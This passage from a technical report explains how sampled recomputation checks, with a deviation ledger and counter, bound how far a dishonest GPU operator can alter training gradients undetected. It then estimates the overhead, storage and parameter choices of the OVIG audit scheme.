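so a value of 1 means that the two gradients differ by the full length of the cap. The rare honest outliers, about ten times the usual size, give $z$ a *heavy tail*.

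Ge and colleagues set a normal threshold of 0.0016 for the language model RoBERTa, but 22 steps exceeded it in one honest run of RoBERTa-large. If the verifier stopped a run whenever a checked step exceeded this threshold, it would reject this honest run about 90% of the time. Their threshold for unusual steps, 0.01185, would leave more room for honest outliers. But a dishonest GPU operator could then deviate by a total of 168 times the cap over 14,210 steps without failing a check.

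#### Three regions and two limits

The verifier therefore treats three ranges of discrepancy differently. For RoBERTa, the rules are:

| Region | Discrepancy | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Body | at most 0.0016 in FP32 | Accepts the step and adds $z$ to a running total, the *ledger*. Stops the run if the ledger exceeds 0.088. |
| Ambiguity | above 0.0016 in FP32, but at most 0.01185 from an FP64 recomputation | Accepts the step and adds 1 to a counter. Stops the run if the counter exceeds 25. |
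| Rejection | above 0.0016 in FP32 and above 0.01185 from the FP64 recomputation | Stops the run. |

The verifier counts the steps that pass the FP64 recomputation, because a dishonest GPU operator could deliberately trigger the recomputation and keep altered results within its wider limit.

Here is how four checks might go under these limits, with invented measurements:

| Check | FP32 discrepancy | FP64 discrepancy | Ledger | Counter | Result |
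|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00003 | not needed | 0.00003 | 0 | accepted |
| B | 0.00400 | 0.00020 | 0.00003 | 1 | accepted |
| C | 0.00150 | not needed | 0.00153 | 1 | accepted |
| D | 0.01500 | 0.01400 | 0.00153 | 1 | run stopped |

Check B looks like an honest outlier. Check C could come from a dishonest GPU staying just below the normal threshold. It passes this single check, but a GPU that deviated by 0.0015 on every step would exceed the ledger limit at the 59th check, about 590 steps into the run. The researchers estimate that an honest RoBERTa run should use at most 43% of the ledger on average.

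#### The limit on total deviation

The ledger records only checked steps, but it also limits the total over unchecked ones. Let $G_T$ be the total deviation in the body region over the whole run and $Z_T$ the part that reaches the ledger. With a checking probability of $p = 0.1$, $Z_T$ should be about a tenth of $G_T$. A large total is therefore unlikely to leave the ledger below its limit $K$:

$$\Pr[G_T \ge G,\ Z_T \le K] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(pG-K)^2}{2p(1-p)\tau(G+\tau)+\tfrac{2}{3}\tau(pG-K)}\right),$$

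where $\tau$ is the normal threshold and $G$ is any total for which $pG$ exceeds $K$. For RoBERTa, the chance that a total above about 1.37 goes unnoticed is at most 0.5%.

The counter gives a similar limit. A run with more than 347 ambiguous steps would pass the counter with probability at most 4.5%. Each ambiguous step can deviate by up to 0.01185, so 347 of them add up to about 4.11 to the tolerated deviation. The total exceeds 5.48 times the cap with probability at most 5%, whereas the single wide threshold would allow 168 times the cap. The corresponding figures are 9.50 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

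The bound holds even if a GPU's behavior changes in response to earlier steps, provided the next check is unpredictable. Badly calibrated limits would stop honest runs, but the bound would still be valid for the limits in use.

A completely forged gradient adds about 1 to such a total. In the attacks Ge and colleagues tried, small deviations steered the model in proportion to their size, so a total of 5.48 is comparable to forging five or six of the 14,210 steps.

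#### What the ledger leaves open

This total excludes forged steps large enough to fail a check. The verifier catches those only by sampling, and it catches at least one of $M$ such steps with probability $1-0.9^M$, which is 99.5% for 50 steps but only 41% for five. Ge and colleagues accept this because 50 forged steps raised scores by about 2.3 points on one of their tasks and by less than one point on the others.

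An attacker who wanted to expose one person's data might need fewer steps. The paper's worst-case formula allows privacy loss to grow by a factor of about $2N\sqrt{M/T}$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $M$ the number of forged steps and $T$ the total number of steps. For 50 forged steps in a RoBERTa run with 363,846 examples, that factor is about 43,000, although the paper mentions only a factor in the hundreds. Tests of two privacy attacks found no measurable extra leakage, but the forged gradients in those tests were designed to improve accuracy, not to expose anyone's data.

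The limits also depend on the length of the run, because honest rounding differences keep adding to the ledger. One GPT-2 run was estimated to use 73% of the ledger's limit, so an honest run 40% longer would probably exceed it. Raising the limit for longer runs also lets a dishonest GPU hide more total deviation.

#### Overhead

At a 10% checking rate, the system increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9% on eight language-model tasks. Training entirely inside the protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. Checking adds relatively little time because the CPU recomputes selected steps in the background while training continues, and certifies the model only after every check has passed. At a 15% checking rate, the 64 CPU cores available for checking had trouble keeping up on the larger models, and the overhead reached 30.2%.

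Checks added more overhead for the image classifier, so Ge and colleagues measured it at lower rates. The overhead was 13.0% with 2% of steps checked and 30.6% with 5% checked. The classifier's total of 2.51 assumes a 10% rate. Checking 2% of steps with the same limits raises the total to 12.66.

#### A ledger for OVIG

OVIG has no ledger, but it could include one. Its tolerance is three times the largest difference seen in calibration, so an honest interval should typically use at most a third of it. Over 25 checks, an honest provider would then use at most about eight tolerances in total, and one who always deviated by the full tolerance would use 25. A limit of ten would separate the two. However, 25 checks would give only a rough estimate of the total deviation over 500 intervals, and OVIG's designers haven't tested a ledger.

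### What an OVIG audit costs

Su and colleagues estimated costs for fine-tuning one matrix of Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million weights, for a million steps on an RTX 4090. The table gives the total computation, including the committee's work, as a multiple of training without an audit:

| Stride | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.21 | 16.47 | 26.80 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.53 |
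| 2,000 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.28 |

With one-step intervals, the provider must hash its weights after every step, and the committee spends most of its time loading and authenticating records. At a stride of 2,000 and a 5% sampling rate, the reported overhead falls to 14.3%.

That figure may be too low. Five committee members each replay 5% of the steps, which adds up to 25% of the training. The same paper puts the committee's cost at $6.20. Its other figures imply a rate of roughly $0.70 per GPU-hour, so $6.20 would pay for about nine GPU-hours, or about 27% of the training time. The overhead calculation uses only 4.58 hours.

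The overhead also excludes calibration. Replaying five intervals of 2,000 steps on ten GPUs takes 100,000 steps, a tenth of the whole run. Customers can spread this computation over several jobs only by reusing the boundary, which is risky when the dataset changes.

Longer strides save far more storage than computation. Increasing the stride from 1 to 2,000 cut the provider's records from 90.60 TiB to 46.48 GiB. At a 5% sampling rate, the data sent to each committee member fell from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB. But storage grows with the number of trained weights. Recording all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in FP32 at the same 501 points would take about 14 TB, or 42 TB with AdamW's two running averages.

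Su and colleagues also compared OVIG with the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues. By their estimate, the logs add 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and need about 1,149 times as much storage and transmission. The comparison favours OVIG because the set-up trains only one matrix, while the logs must cover the whole model's computation. It also doesn't account for the exact match that the logs' extra computation and storage make possible.

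### Setting the stride, safety factor and sampling rate

The customer should first decide what share of honest runs may fail and how short a burst of cheating the audit must catch. The other choices then follow in this order:

1. **Stride.** Start with the longest stride that keeps false rejections and adaptive attacks within the customer's limits, because it is cheapest. A customer worried about a short, targeted attack should consider a shorter one.
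2. **Safety factor.** Use the smallest factor that keeps false rejections low enough on new honest runs. Then repeat the adaptive attack with the enlarged boundary.
3. **Sampling rate.** Check enough intervals to make cheating unprofitable with a deposit the provider can afford. Su and colleagues suggest 5% or 10% for their example.

The sampling rate affects the safety factor in turn. If a customer allows 0.5% of honest runs to fail, the false rejection rate per check can be about 0.02% with 25 checks, but only 0.01% with 50. A customer who doubles the sampling rate may therefore need a larger safety factor, and would have to test the attack again.
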